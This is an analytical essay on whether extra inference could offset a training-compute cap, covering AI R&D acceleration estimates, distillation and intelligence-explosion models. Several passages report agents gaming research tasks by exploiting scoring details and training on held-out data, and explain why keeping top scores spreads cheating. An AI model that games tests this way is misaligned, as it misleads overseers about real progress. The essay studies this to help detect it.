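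These figures measure effort, and it is hard to tell how much useful research that effort produced. OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since records began in January 2025, but the company also had far more chips. The agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored runs. High-level planning was a minimal share of their output.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

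OpenAI reports that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July across several levels of task difficulty. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam interpreted the company's data as showing flat success rates on real research tasks. The data are open to dispute because an AI classifier decided which tasks succeeded, and researchers may have given agents harder tasks as the agents improved.

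Anthropic's September document on measuring the pace of AI development includes an R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development work Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings and may share a bias about how much Claude contributes. The company found no sustained doubling in its overall rate of progress.

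METR ran a later investigation from 12 August to 29 October 2026, working with Anthropic's staff and newer data from inside the company. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the estimate was 1.9 times. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that it was about 1.7 without the newest unreleased models, and that METR's staff hadn't expected much acceleration.

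METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause this speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty. If AI accounted for 80 per cent of the increase from 1 to 1.9 times the old rate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times that rate.

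This is the best evidence so far that AI assistance can speed up AI progress without faster growth in training compute. But Anthropic was not under a cap, and the assistants that helped its researchers came from training runs a cap might have forbidden. The true acceleration could also be smaller, because the benchmark index favours tasks that are easy to check and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

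Outsiders can't examine most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing this evidence could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He also said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

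Reports of individual productivity are much higher than METR's estimate. Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that this implies each researcher's effective output has at least doubled, although some of his colleagues disagree.

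How much individual productivity gains speed up overall progress is just as uncertain. Anthropic had estimated that staff productivity would have to rise by about ten times the roughly fourfold gain it had observed to double its overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold speed-up of each person's work would be enough. If that guess is right, a doubled pace would imply a speed-up less than half as large as Anthropic's staff reported.

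None of these company figures separates the effect of inference from the effect of training. Anthropic's staff used Claude far more in September than in January, but they also got several better models during those months. They might have sped up because they used more inference, because each token was more useful, or both.

### More inference or a better model?

To measure how much inference contributes, researchers need to give the same model different amounts of inference on the same research tasks. Jaffe and Sherburn did this with Opus 5.0, and the table shows their results alongside those for other Anthropic models.

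| Model | Reasoning setting | Compute multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | limited to 24,000 tokens of thinking | 0.12 | 0.05 to 0.24 |
| Opus 4.7 | maximum | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.95 |
| Opus 5.0 | low | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.93 |
| Opus 5.0 | medium | 0.97 | 0.58 to 1.81 |
| Opus 5.0 | maximum | 1.29 | 0.69 to 2.33 |
| Opus 5.5 | maximum | 2.30 | 1.15 to 4.37 |

Moving Opus 5.0 from low to maximum effort raised its multiplier about 2.2-fold, so it needed less than half the experiment time to reach the same score. But even at low effort, Opus 5.0 was nearly five times as efficient as Opus 4.5 and about as efficient as Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. If Opus 4.5 used at least as many tokens as Opus 5.0 did at low effort, more inference explains at most about a third of the improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.0 at maximum effort, measured on a log scale.

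The researchers then made Opus 5.0 think even more by requiring it to produce at least 200,000 tokens between experiments, unless the current experiment finished first. The model often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early, and it searched the literature more widely. The multiplier rose by 38 per cent, while the total cost per attempt, including the coding agent and the chip, rose by 53 per cent.

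The confidence interval for that gain runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have had no effect. If the estimate is accurate, the extra thinking was worth 1.4 months of recent progress in models. It also brought Opus 5.0 close enough to Opus 5.5 that the test showed no clear difference between them, though Opus 5.0 then cost 42 per cent more than the newer model. A company with capped training compute would want extra thinking to make up for a much larger difference in training than the one between these two models.

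Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* allows a rougher comparison. It covers 153 runs by 18 models and lists results at 24 hours beside final results. Results are measured in training steps, and fewer is better.

| Model | Steps at 24 hours | Final steps | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 days |
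| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 days |

Opus 4.8 took three days to do slightly better than Opus 5 had done in one, and GPT-5.6 Sol took six. On this task, a modest increase in running time, three to six times, made up for the difference between models. All four models kept improving after the first day. But longer runs used more experiments as well as more inference, and these are each model's best results, which partly reflect luck. The companies haven't published the models' training compute, so we can't convert these ratios into an inference multiplier like the one estimated earlier.

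METR's speedrun test also found that better models gained more from extra spending. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made little or no progress after spending the first small amounts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each improved by a roughly constant amount with every doubling of the budget, even as budgets reached thousands of dollars. Like the gpt-oss comparison, this suggests that a capped model could fall further behind when both sides spend more. Again, most of the money went on experiments.

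Inference seems most useful when it reduces the number of experiments a company has to run. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026), from Meta and two British universities, tested agents that could propose many more ideas than they could test. The researchers added a language model that reasoned about which idea was most promising, using earlier results without running new trials. This raised the average score on a set of machine-learning tasks from 0.684 to 0.711. A version that could also run small pilot experiments scored 0.729. Both versions matched the original agent's 24-hour performance in about 15 hours.

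The researchers didn't retrain the language model that chose between ideas, so better training can't explain the gain. But they did change the agent's procedure, and someone had to discover that the new procedure used tokens well, so a company can't get the same benefit just by raising an existing agent's token limit.

Predicting results could save experiments in the same way, because an agent that predicts well needs to run only those whose outcomes are in doubt. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results in the same run. The models have closed about half of the gap between the accuracy of repeating the last score and the best accuracy that chance variation allows. On the current trend, future models would close 90 per cent of the gap by about October 2030.

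Very few tests on research tasks hold the model fixed and vary only inference, and this is the main gap in the evidence. The clearest one covers a single model on six tasks, and its uncertainty intervals are too wide to rule out that the largest budget gave no benefit. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared seven models on 36 AI research and development tasks using the same agent program, which isolates differences between models but doesn't measure how much each would gain from a larger budget. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that without matched and published budgets, nobody can tell whether a result came from a better method or a larger budget.

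To test whether more inference can make up for less training compute, researchers could compare two models made with the same methods but different, known amounts of training compute. They would give both models the same limit on experiments, then increase inference for the model with less training compute until it matched the other's performance or stopped improving. No published study seems to have done this for AI research. *RSIGym* (2026), a test environment, lets researchers vary an agent's total budget while keeping everything else the same. But the agent has to divide that budget between generating data, training models and evaluating them, so researchers would still have to separate the effects of inference from those of experiments.

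### Why do repeated attempts help less when results are hard to check?

As with the programs and mathematics problems above, repeated attempts help only if someone can identify the best one, which may be far better than the average. In *ResearchGym* (2026), agents tried to improve on published AI research. On one task, they scored 30.8 on average but 80.4 in the best of three runs.

To measure how much worse models perform without scores to guide them, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks and gave the models no scores as they worked. The multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for Opus 4.5, but four tasks are too few to establish the size of the drop. Both models built their own tests, though Opus 4.5's often failed to predict the real score.

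A company that tests many changes and keeps the one with the best score can overestimate its gain, even if the scores are right on average. Suppose an agent tries 650 useless changes, about the number of variants GPT-5.5 produced in METR's test, and random noise in the speed measurements has a standard deviation of 0.3 per cent. The best-scoring change will typically appear to increase speed by about 0.9 per cent (3.1 standard deviations), nearly as much as the real gain GPT-5.5 achieved.

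Repeating the winning run eight times and averaging the new results would cut the standard deviation to about 0.11 per cent, and the false gain would probably disappear. METR told its agents to confirm promising changes this way, then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times itself. This is practical when a run takes under two minutes. If each confirmation needs a week on thousands of chips, the company will have to accept more false discoveries or test fewer ideas.

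Selecting the highest-scoring attempt can also reward cheating. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a real improvement and a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw in the scoring that earns a higher score. After 100 attempts, there is about a 10 per cent chance of at least one real improvement and a 63 per cent chance of at least one cheat. A company that keeps the highest-scoring attempt will therefore usually keep a cheat. Even if an auditor catches nine out of ten cheats, the rest will be as common as real improvements.

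In METR's speedrun test, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both produced changes that relied on details of the scoring. One change stopped training at the first check where the model reached the accuracy target, and another froze part of the network once the model was very close to the target. The maintainer thought late freezing was a reasonable technique, but rejected this version because it was too closely fitted to the contest's target to be useful elsewhere.

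The most common violation in TasteVal was training on data reserved for checking, which accounted for a third of the invalid submissions. Jaffe and Sherburn used an AI auditor with access to every log, and confirmed its findings by hand. They had to replace the official submission in up to 10 per cent of runs for some models, but in none for Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1. They credit careful prompts and task design for part of the low rate. Designing and implementing each task took an average of 30 hours, and the tasks were small problems that their creators understood well. In new research, people may not know enough about the right answer to design a score that agents can't exploit.

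## Can the results of costly inference be trained back into a capped model?

A company can train its model on some of the results the model produced using a lot of inference compute, so that it later reaches similar answers with less. This works best where software can check the answers. Nobody has publicly shown that a company can repeat the process with a language model enough times to make up for a large gap in training compute.

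If the results of costly inference could be trained back into the model, both the cost and the delay would shrink. With an inference multiplier of 66, the company in the earlier examples could do the work of about 18,000 human researchers, with each copy of the model working at 0.23 times human speed on the 750-token service. If further training cut the number of tokens needed by 90%, the same number of copies would each work at a little over twice human speed and together do the work of about 180,000 researchers.

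### Amplification and distillation

Ord discusses a process called iterated distillation and amplification. The developer first amplifies a model, improving its answers by giving it more inference, for example through search or longer reasoning. The developer then distils the result by training a model to give answers of the same quality without the extra inference, and repeats both steps with each new model.

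The distilled model is usually a little worse than the amplified one it learned from, but better than the original. Each round therefore starts from a better model, and the same amount of search can produce better results than before. The new model can be trained from scratch or made by training the old one further. Further training takes far less compute, which matters under a cap.

The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes a version of this idea that the AI researcher Paul Christiano developed for safety. A person works with several copies of a model, and the developer trains the next model to match what this team can do. The method was meant to help people supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge alone. A company that only wanted faster research could leave the person out and rely on automatic checks.

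### How AlphaGo Zero did it

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero is the best-known success. It started from a randomly initialised neural network and learned without human games. Like AlphaZero, it used the network to guide a search, which called the network thousands of times and so chose much better moves than the network did alone.

In each round, the program played 25,000 games against itself using the search. DeepMind then trained the network on those games to predict the moves the search had chosen and which player had won.

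After 36 hours AlphaGo Zero had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol, and within 72 hours it was beating that version by 100 games to none. It stopped improving after 40 days and 29 million games. Ord calculates that this was about 1,160 rounds, or one every 50 minutes. He gives these strengths on the Elo scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one:

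| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| Best human players | low 3,000s |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

The final network played at professional level with no search, so training had clearly stored a lot of what earlier searches found. But adding search back raised its rating by 2,130 Elo points. Without it, the network would be expected to win only about 2 per cent of games against AlphaGo Lee. Even in this very successful case, superhuman play needed heavy inference on every move. A capped company should likewise expect to keep paying for inference on its hardest problems, though it would start from a better model.

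Go is an unusually easy case. The rules are exact, so a program can look ahead and predict exactly how each move will change the board. Every game ends with a clear winner. The program always has an opponent of its own strength, and it can play as many games as the company's computers can run.

AI research has no such rules, and its closest equivalent to a finished game is an experiment. Small experiments are cheap enough to run in huge numbers. Andrej Karpathy's agent tested each change with a five-minute training run on one H100, and 29 million such tests would cost about $5 million at $2 per chip-hour. A model trained on the results might become very good at improving five-minute runs. But the same changes may not help a three-month run, and a company can't run 29 million three-month experiments.

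### Applying the method to language models

One way to apply the method here is to create synthetic data, which is training text written by a model. A reasoning model produces many proofs and programs, using a lot of compute on each, software tests them, and the company adds the best ones to the training data for its next model. Ord cites reports that OpenAI may have trained o3 this way, on the output of many runs of o1.

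He suggests a looser version for work with no definite right answer. A model could write many essays, edit them heavily, and grade them for accuracy, insight and originality, and the company would keep the best. A company could also use inference to pick out the human writing worth training on. The internet has about 30 times as much text as OpenAI used to pre-train GPT-4, but a lot of it is poor.

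Ord thinks the main direct effect of synthetic data for an uncapped company would be to let pre-training grow again after good text had run short. A cap removes that benefit, so better data then helps only by making each permitted FLOP more productive.

Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own graded attempts. But it often teaches the model to reason for longer, so each answer takes more compute. To keep the improvement while using less compute per answer, the developer has to add a distillation step that rewards the model for shorter solutions or trains it to imitate them.

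Take the hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters described earlier, which took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Suppose it makes 100 million attempts at hard problems, each 10,000 tokens long, and 1 per cent pass the tests. The compute for one round is

- generating the attempts: 10^12 tokens × 2 × 10^11 FLOP = 2 × 10^23 FLOP
- training on the million successes: 10^10 tokens × 6 × 10^11 FLOP = 6 × 10^21 FLOP.

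About 97 per cent of the compute in a round goes on inference, and the whole round takes about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. If a rule counted all of that compute, the company could do about 44 rounds before they added up to as much as the original training run. If the rule counted only the final training step, the company could do 1,500. On these numbers, compute wouldn't stop a company from trying the method, even under a fairly strict rule.

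### Why might the improvement stop?

Unreliable checking does more damage here than in ordinary repeated sampling. In the earlier example, half of the answers the imperfect checker accepted were wrong. If the company trains on those answers, the next round starts with a model that has learned the mistakes.

Cheating carries over in the same way. An attempt that exploits a flaw in the tests looks like a success, so training on it makes that kind of cheating more common. *AI Alignment* notes that even in Go, a capable but badly aligned player could achieve some feature of the game other than winning. A company that trained on its agents' highest-scoring experiments would need to remove the ones that cheated before each round of training, because any it missed would lead to more cheating in the next round.

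Filtering also favours problems the model can already solve. Suppose the model has a 50 per cent chance of solving half of the problems on each attempt, and a 0.1 per cent chance of solving the other half. After 100 attempts at each problem, the easy ones supply 99.8 per cent of the correct solutions. Keeping only one solution per problem raises the hard problems' share of the training set, but only to 9 per cent, because the model never solves most of them. The company can spend more attempts on the hard problems, but the compute needed for each new example rises.

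Ord has another objection, which concerns reinforcement learning in particular. He thinks it is extremely inefficient for frontier models, because it extracts so little information from each unit of compute. In pre-training, the model makes a prediction at every token and immediately finds out what the right token was, so 10,000 tokens of text give it 10,000 corrections. In reinforcement learning it may write 10,000 tokens and then receive a single grade, right or wrong. If p is the chance of success, that grade carries on average

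−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. This comes to one bit when p is a half and only 0.08 bits when p is 1 per cent.

He cites Grok 4 as evidence. xAI used about 10^26 FLOP to post-train it, but its performance doesn't seem to have improved much. He rightly calls this evidence inconclusive, since xAI may have used the compute badly. Bits also differ in value. Learning that a proof works may be more useful than learning thousands of successive words from a blog.

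Distillation avoids much of the inefficiency. Once the model has found a successful solution, every token of that solution can serve as a target, as in pre-training. Muennighoff and colleagues got most of their model's improvement from a short fine-tuning run on worked solutions, but a stronger Google model had written the reasoning in those solutions. A company trying to get past the frontier has no stronger model to copy, so it must find the solutions itself, which takes a lot of inference and has a low success rate.

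Even if every round works, the gains may shrink. Suppose the first round is worth half an order of magnitude of training compute, and each later round is worth a fixed fraction q of the one before. However many rounds the company does, the total can't exceed

0.5 ÷ (1 − q)

orders of magnitude. If q is 0.5, the limit is one order of magnitude. If it is 0.7, the limit is about 1.7, or a factor of 46, slightly more than the 37-fold gap after three years in the earlier example. If it is 0.9, the limit is five orders of magnitude, and the cap would hardly matter. No developer has published a series of rounds from which outsiders could estimate q for a language model.

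Ord writes that the process could also fail because it needs a larger model at each step, takes too long per round, or requires years of engineering. It might also work only in mathematics and programming. As of October 2025, he had seen no company use it successfully on language models, and he thought this should lower expectations. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because AI companies rarely publish their training methods and would have good reason to keep this one secret.

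### Are companies already preparing for it?

The method needs inference that takes little compute, and one way to get that is to make models smaller. The usual recipe for dividing training compute between parameters and tokens is called Chinchilla, after the DeepMind model it was introduced with. Ruiloba Portilla found in August 2026 that developers increasingly use fewer parameters and more tokens than under this recipe. Model size relative to the Chinchilla size fell by 42% a year, halving about every 15 months.

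Models can't keep shrinking indefinitely. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by de Vries that the critical size is around 30 per cent of the Chinchilla figure. At the observed rate, a model that began at the Chinchilla size would reach that point in a little over two years. Other work cited in the same analysis is more optimistic about very small models, but Huang and colleagues found a size below which a model can't learn rare, complex tasks, even with unlimited data, because common tasks use up its capacity. If the skills that matter in research are rare, a small model could lose the skills the company was trying to distil into it.

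Ruiloba Portilla also found that newer models score higher with the same number of tokens, as one would expect if companies were distilling long reasoning into shorter reasoning. But better data or training methods would produce the same pattern, and companies have an obvious reason to build small models anyway, to serve customers cheaply. With inference prices also falling fast, Ruiloba Portilla concludes that the conditions for the loop are in place but that the loop itself is "not directly observable" in the data.

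### Has recent progress come from better pre-training?

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the perplexity of 13 of the company's base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained. The data allow a partial test of how much a company can gain without better pre-training. Pachocki wanted developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure and, eventually, as a basis for limits.

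Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like", and one looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Doing this for every token in a text and averaging gives

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token).

Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity. Lower values of both are better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of zero. No model will reach zero, because some of any text is unpredictable, and nobody knows the lowest achievable value.

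OpenAI tested its models on part of its internal code that it had kept out of their training data. The last column converts each figure into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026 | about 0.76 | 47% |

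Most of the improvement after GPT-4 came late. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to log-perplexity over time. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

Pre-training strength therefore seems to have changed little between GPT-4, in March 2023, and GPT-5.2, in December 2025. The first line falls by about 0.08 in total from 2022 to early 2026, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for that much. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception, but the line is too smooth to show it.

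Meanwhile, OpenAI's models became far more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score for many benchmarks, GPT-4 got about 126 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, got about 150. GPT-4 held the top score for roughly a year, so nearly all of the 24-point rise came in the following 17 months or so, a rate of 17 points a year. The top score then rose another 17 points in the 13 months from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, or 16 a year, while perplexity began to drop quickly. On this measure, progress was about as fast when pre-training was nearly flat as when it was improving rapidly.

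That is good evidence that a developer can get a lot out of base models of roughly constant quality by teaching them to reason and letting them reason at length. It is weaker evidence about a compute cap, because constant perplexity doesn't mean constant training compute. Raschka says he would still love to see the same chart plotted against training FLOP. OpenAI could have reached the same perplexity with less compute as its methods improved, or used more compute to reach it with a smaller model. It also greatly expanded reinforcement learning in these years, which perplexity doesn't measure. A cap on pre-training and post-training together might have blocked some of the training that made GPT-5 better than GPT-4.

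The gains may also be hard to repeat. Switching from models that answer immediately to models that reason at length is a one-time change, and developers have already made it with the base models of 2026.

### How reliable is the series?

Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artefact of the measurement. The held-out dataset is small and consists entirely of code. Adding more code to the pre-training data could lower a model's perplexity on code without improving the model as much at other things. OpenAI acknowledges the general problem in a footnote, saying that, given their training data, the ability to predict code is a poor guide to how good GPT-2 and GPT-3 were.

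A change in tokens could also hide progress. OpenAI switched to a new set of tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published figures correct for this. If the same code took 5 per cent fewer of the new tokens, each token would cover more code, and the log-perplexity of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. An improvement of 0.05 over GPT-4 would then look like no improvement. This could make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was, but it wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the switch.

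Pachocki attributes that fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation, though he says AI made meaningful contributions to the design of the latest models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar explanation. In gw's account, OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then solved its problems, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used the much larger stock of chips it had built up in the meantime. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together.

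If that account is right, the steep part of the curve mainly reflects catching up, and extrapolating from it would overestimate future progress. The account also combines accumulated research, which a capped company could still use, with larger runs, which it couldn't do. No one outside OpenAI can separate the effects of the two using the published data.

### Is there enough in existing base models?

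Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better pre-training, and that post-training and reasoning draw out abilities the model already has. His best example is that GPT-4 turned out to make good use of a chain of reasoning, which led OpenAI to develop that ability deliberately in its later reasoning models. He also reports that OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results started when it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76.

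The jump in the mathematical example is striking, but we can't tell how much of it came from pre-training. OpenAI was improving its post-training over the same period, and it hasn't published a test in which an older base model received the newest post-training. Pachocki concedes that reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

He expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the 2026 rate and about three years at the old one. If he is right about what drives progress, a cap that returned pre-training to its earlier pace would delay those abilities by two or three years, and distillation would do little to reduce the delay.

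In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) find it plausible that a company could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher relatively efficiently, using only post-training. That system could then most likely build more capable ones, even if the company agreed not to lower its models' perplexity any further. They say it is unclear how much post-training depends on better base models, and they give no probability or worked estimate.

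Their argument is about a limit on perplexity, which would let a company use any amount of compute on reinforcement learning. A cap on total training compute would be tighter, and Ord's point about the low information per FLOP would matter more. But if the cap started now, companies would still have their existing base models, including those from the steep part of the curve. In the worked example above, dozens of rounds of self-training needed no more compute than the model's original training.

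Research judgement is probably the hardest thing to train in this way, because nobody can quickly grade a choice of question. Software can check part of it, though. AI companies have records of many past experiments, and they could ask a model to predict each result and reward it for being right, much as Jaffe and Sherburn did when they tested models' predictions. A model trained this way might waste fewer trials, but it might not ask better questions, since the records cover only experiments somebody thought to run.

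## Could automated research cause an intelligence explosion without larger training runs?

It could, if better methods add to research effort faster than new ideas get harder to find. Estimates disagree on whether this condition holds, and the most recent, from September 2026, suggests that it didn't yet hold at AI companies. A cap on training compute would remove the gains from ever larger training runs, but it would also let a company run many more experiments at the scale of its best models. Expensive inference would be more likely to delay an explosion than to prevent one.

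### When does progress speed itself up?

Suppose automated researchers find a method that makes AI software more efficient. The same chips can then run more of them, and the larger workforce looks for the next method. But as the easy discoveries run out, each new method takes more work to find. Progress speeds up only if the workforce grows faster than the amount of work each new method requires.

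A toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, shows how close the two results can be. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the first doubling takes two months. The same chips can then run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

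Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers needed keeps growing by half with each doubling, every later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months, though in practice physical limits would stop the process.

The dividing line is whether the work doubles each time. Researchers describe it with the return to research, R, which is the number of times software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

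2^(1/R − 1)

times as long as the last. At R = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer, and at R = 3 it takes 37 per cent less time. "Software" covers capability as well as efficiency. An improvement counts as a doubling if it adds as much research output as twice as many copies of the model would.

Progress can be fast for a while even as it slows. If the first doubling takes a month and R is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in just under a year.

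This condition doesn't include the inference multiplier. Forethought considers a case in which the first automated researchers must think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, so that 10 million of them do the work of a few thousand people. Progress starts from this smaller effective workforce, but a method that doubles efficiency still doubles the workforce. A company with a multiplier of 66 needs about six doublings to make up the difference. That takes three years at one doubling every six months, Forethought's estimate of the pace in early 2025, or half a year at one doubling a month.

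### An equation for algorithmic progress

The toy example leaves out experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, include them in an equation for how fast algorithms improve:

dA/dt = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and θ is a constant. How fast the algorithms improve depends on how good they already are and on how much effort goes into research. If φ is below 1, percentage gains get harder as A rises. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work.

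Automated researchers add to the labour supply:

L = H + (A × I) ÷ c,

where H is human labour, I is inference compute, and c is the inference compute needed to run one automated researcher. Better algorithms raise A and so increase the number of researchers. A higher inference multiplier raises c and reduces it.

F combines labour and experiments into one measure of effort. Whitfill and Wu use a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), which economists often use to describe how workers and machines combine in production:

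F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

The weight γ sets the importance of experiments, and ρ sets how easily labour can replace them. When ρ is negative, increasing labour or experiments alone can raise output only up to a ceiling. When ρ is zero, the function becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ), which has no ceiling but gives diminishing returns to labour alone. When ρ is positive, enough labour can make up for a lack of experiments. Whitfill and Wu report the elasticity σ, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − ρ).

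With chips and human labour held constant, the conditions for an explosion are:

| Can labour replace experiments? | ρ | σ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only up to a ceiling | below 0 | below 1 | φ > 1 |
| Yes, with diminishing returns | 0 | 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 |
| Yes, easily | above 0 | above 1 | φ + λ > 1 |

The middle condition is the easiest to derive. Once automated researchers far outnumber people, L grows in proportion to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A raised to the power φ + (1 − γ)λ. The percentage growth rate of A is dA/dt divided by A, so it rises with A only if that power exceeds 1.

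In the top row, effort has a ceiling, so an explosion requires past discoveries to make further percentage gains easier. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion. In the bottom row, the condition is equivalent to R > 1, since R equals λ ÷ (1 − φ). None of the conditions includes c, which confirms that expensive inference affects when an explosion starts but not whether one is possible.

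### How much would expensive inference slow research?

The effect on the pace of research can be surprisingly small. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) takes F as the pace of progress, gives labour and experiments equal weight, and holds K at 1. If present research labour is also 1, the present pace is 1. With ρ = −0.2, the pace becomes

[0.5 + 0.5 × L^(−0.2)]^(−5).

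With unlimited labour, the second term vanishes and the pace reaches 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the present one. With 10,000 times the present labour it is about 15 times, and with 100 times the labour about 6. If each researcher needs 100 times as much inference, a company that would have had 10,000 times the present labour has only 100 times. Its pace falls by less than a factor of three, because most of the missing researchers would have been competing for the same experiments.

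The result changes a lot with ρ:

| ρ | Pace with 100x labour | Pace with 10,000x labour | Ceiling | Loss from a 100-fold inference penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x | 1.01x |
| −0.5 | 3.3x | 3.9x | 4x | 1.2x |
| −0.2 | 6.0x | 15x | 32x | 2.6x |
| −0.1 | 7.7x | 36x | 1,024x | 4.7x |
| 0 | 10x | 100x | none | 10x |
| 0.61 | 35x | 3,200x | none | about 90x |

If experiments are a tight bottleneck, the extra compute needed for inference hardly matters, but automated research can't achieve much anyway. If labour can easily replace experiments, an intelligence explosion is much more plausible, but the company loses nearly the full factor of 100 to the inference penalty. It is therefore inconsistent to argue both that the bottleneck makes this penalty harmless and that automated research would have no limit.

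The automated workforces estimated earlier were smaller than those in the table. If the company has 1,000 human researchers and ρ = −0.2, adding 1.19 million automated ones would make research about 11 times as fast. With a multiplier of 66, the company could add only 18,000, which would make research about 3.5 times as fast. If agents also use 40 times as much compute as the basic estimate assumed, it could add only 450, and research would go about 20 per cent faster.

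Agents also take chips away from experiments. Suppose a company uses all its research chips for experiments, and running agents on all of them instead would give it 10,000 times its present labour. At ρ = −0.2, the best split gives agents 18 per cent of the chips and produces a pace of about 10, compared with 15 if the same 10,000-fold labour ran on separate chips. With a 100-fold inference penalty, the best split gives agents 32 per cent, which leaves fewer chips for experiments, and the pace is about 3.2. The penalty therefore reduces the pace by a factor of 3.1, slightly more than before.

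These figures treat ten researchers as equal to one who works ten times as fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate the effects of number and speed separately. With their middle assumptions, having N times as many researchers multiplies the pace by N^0.3, and having researchers who think s times as fast multiplies it by s^0.5. Replacing each person with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast would therefore multiply the pace by about 15. After comparing this result with surveys and other methods, they estimate an initial speed-up of 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8.

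A capped company might start lower. At the earlier figure of 0.23 of human speed for long chains of reasoning, it would need about 78,000 copies to do the work of 18,000 people. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, the same formula gives

78^0.3 × 0.23^0.5 = about 1.8,

just below the bottom of Davidson and Houlden's range.

### Are experiments really the bottleneck?

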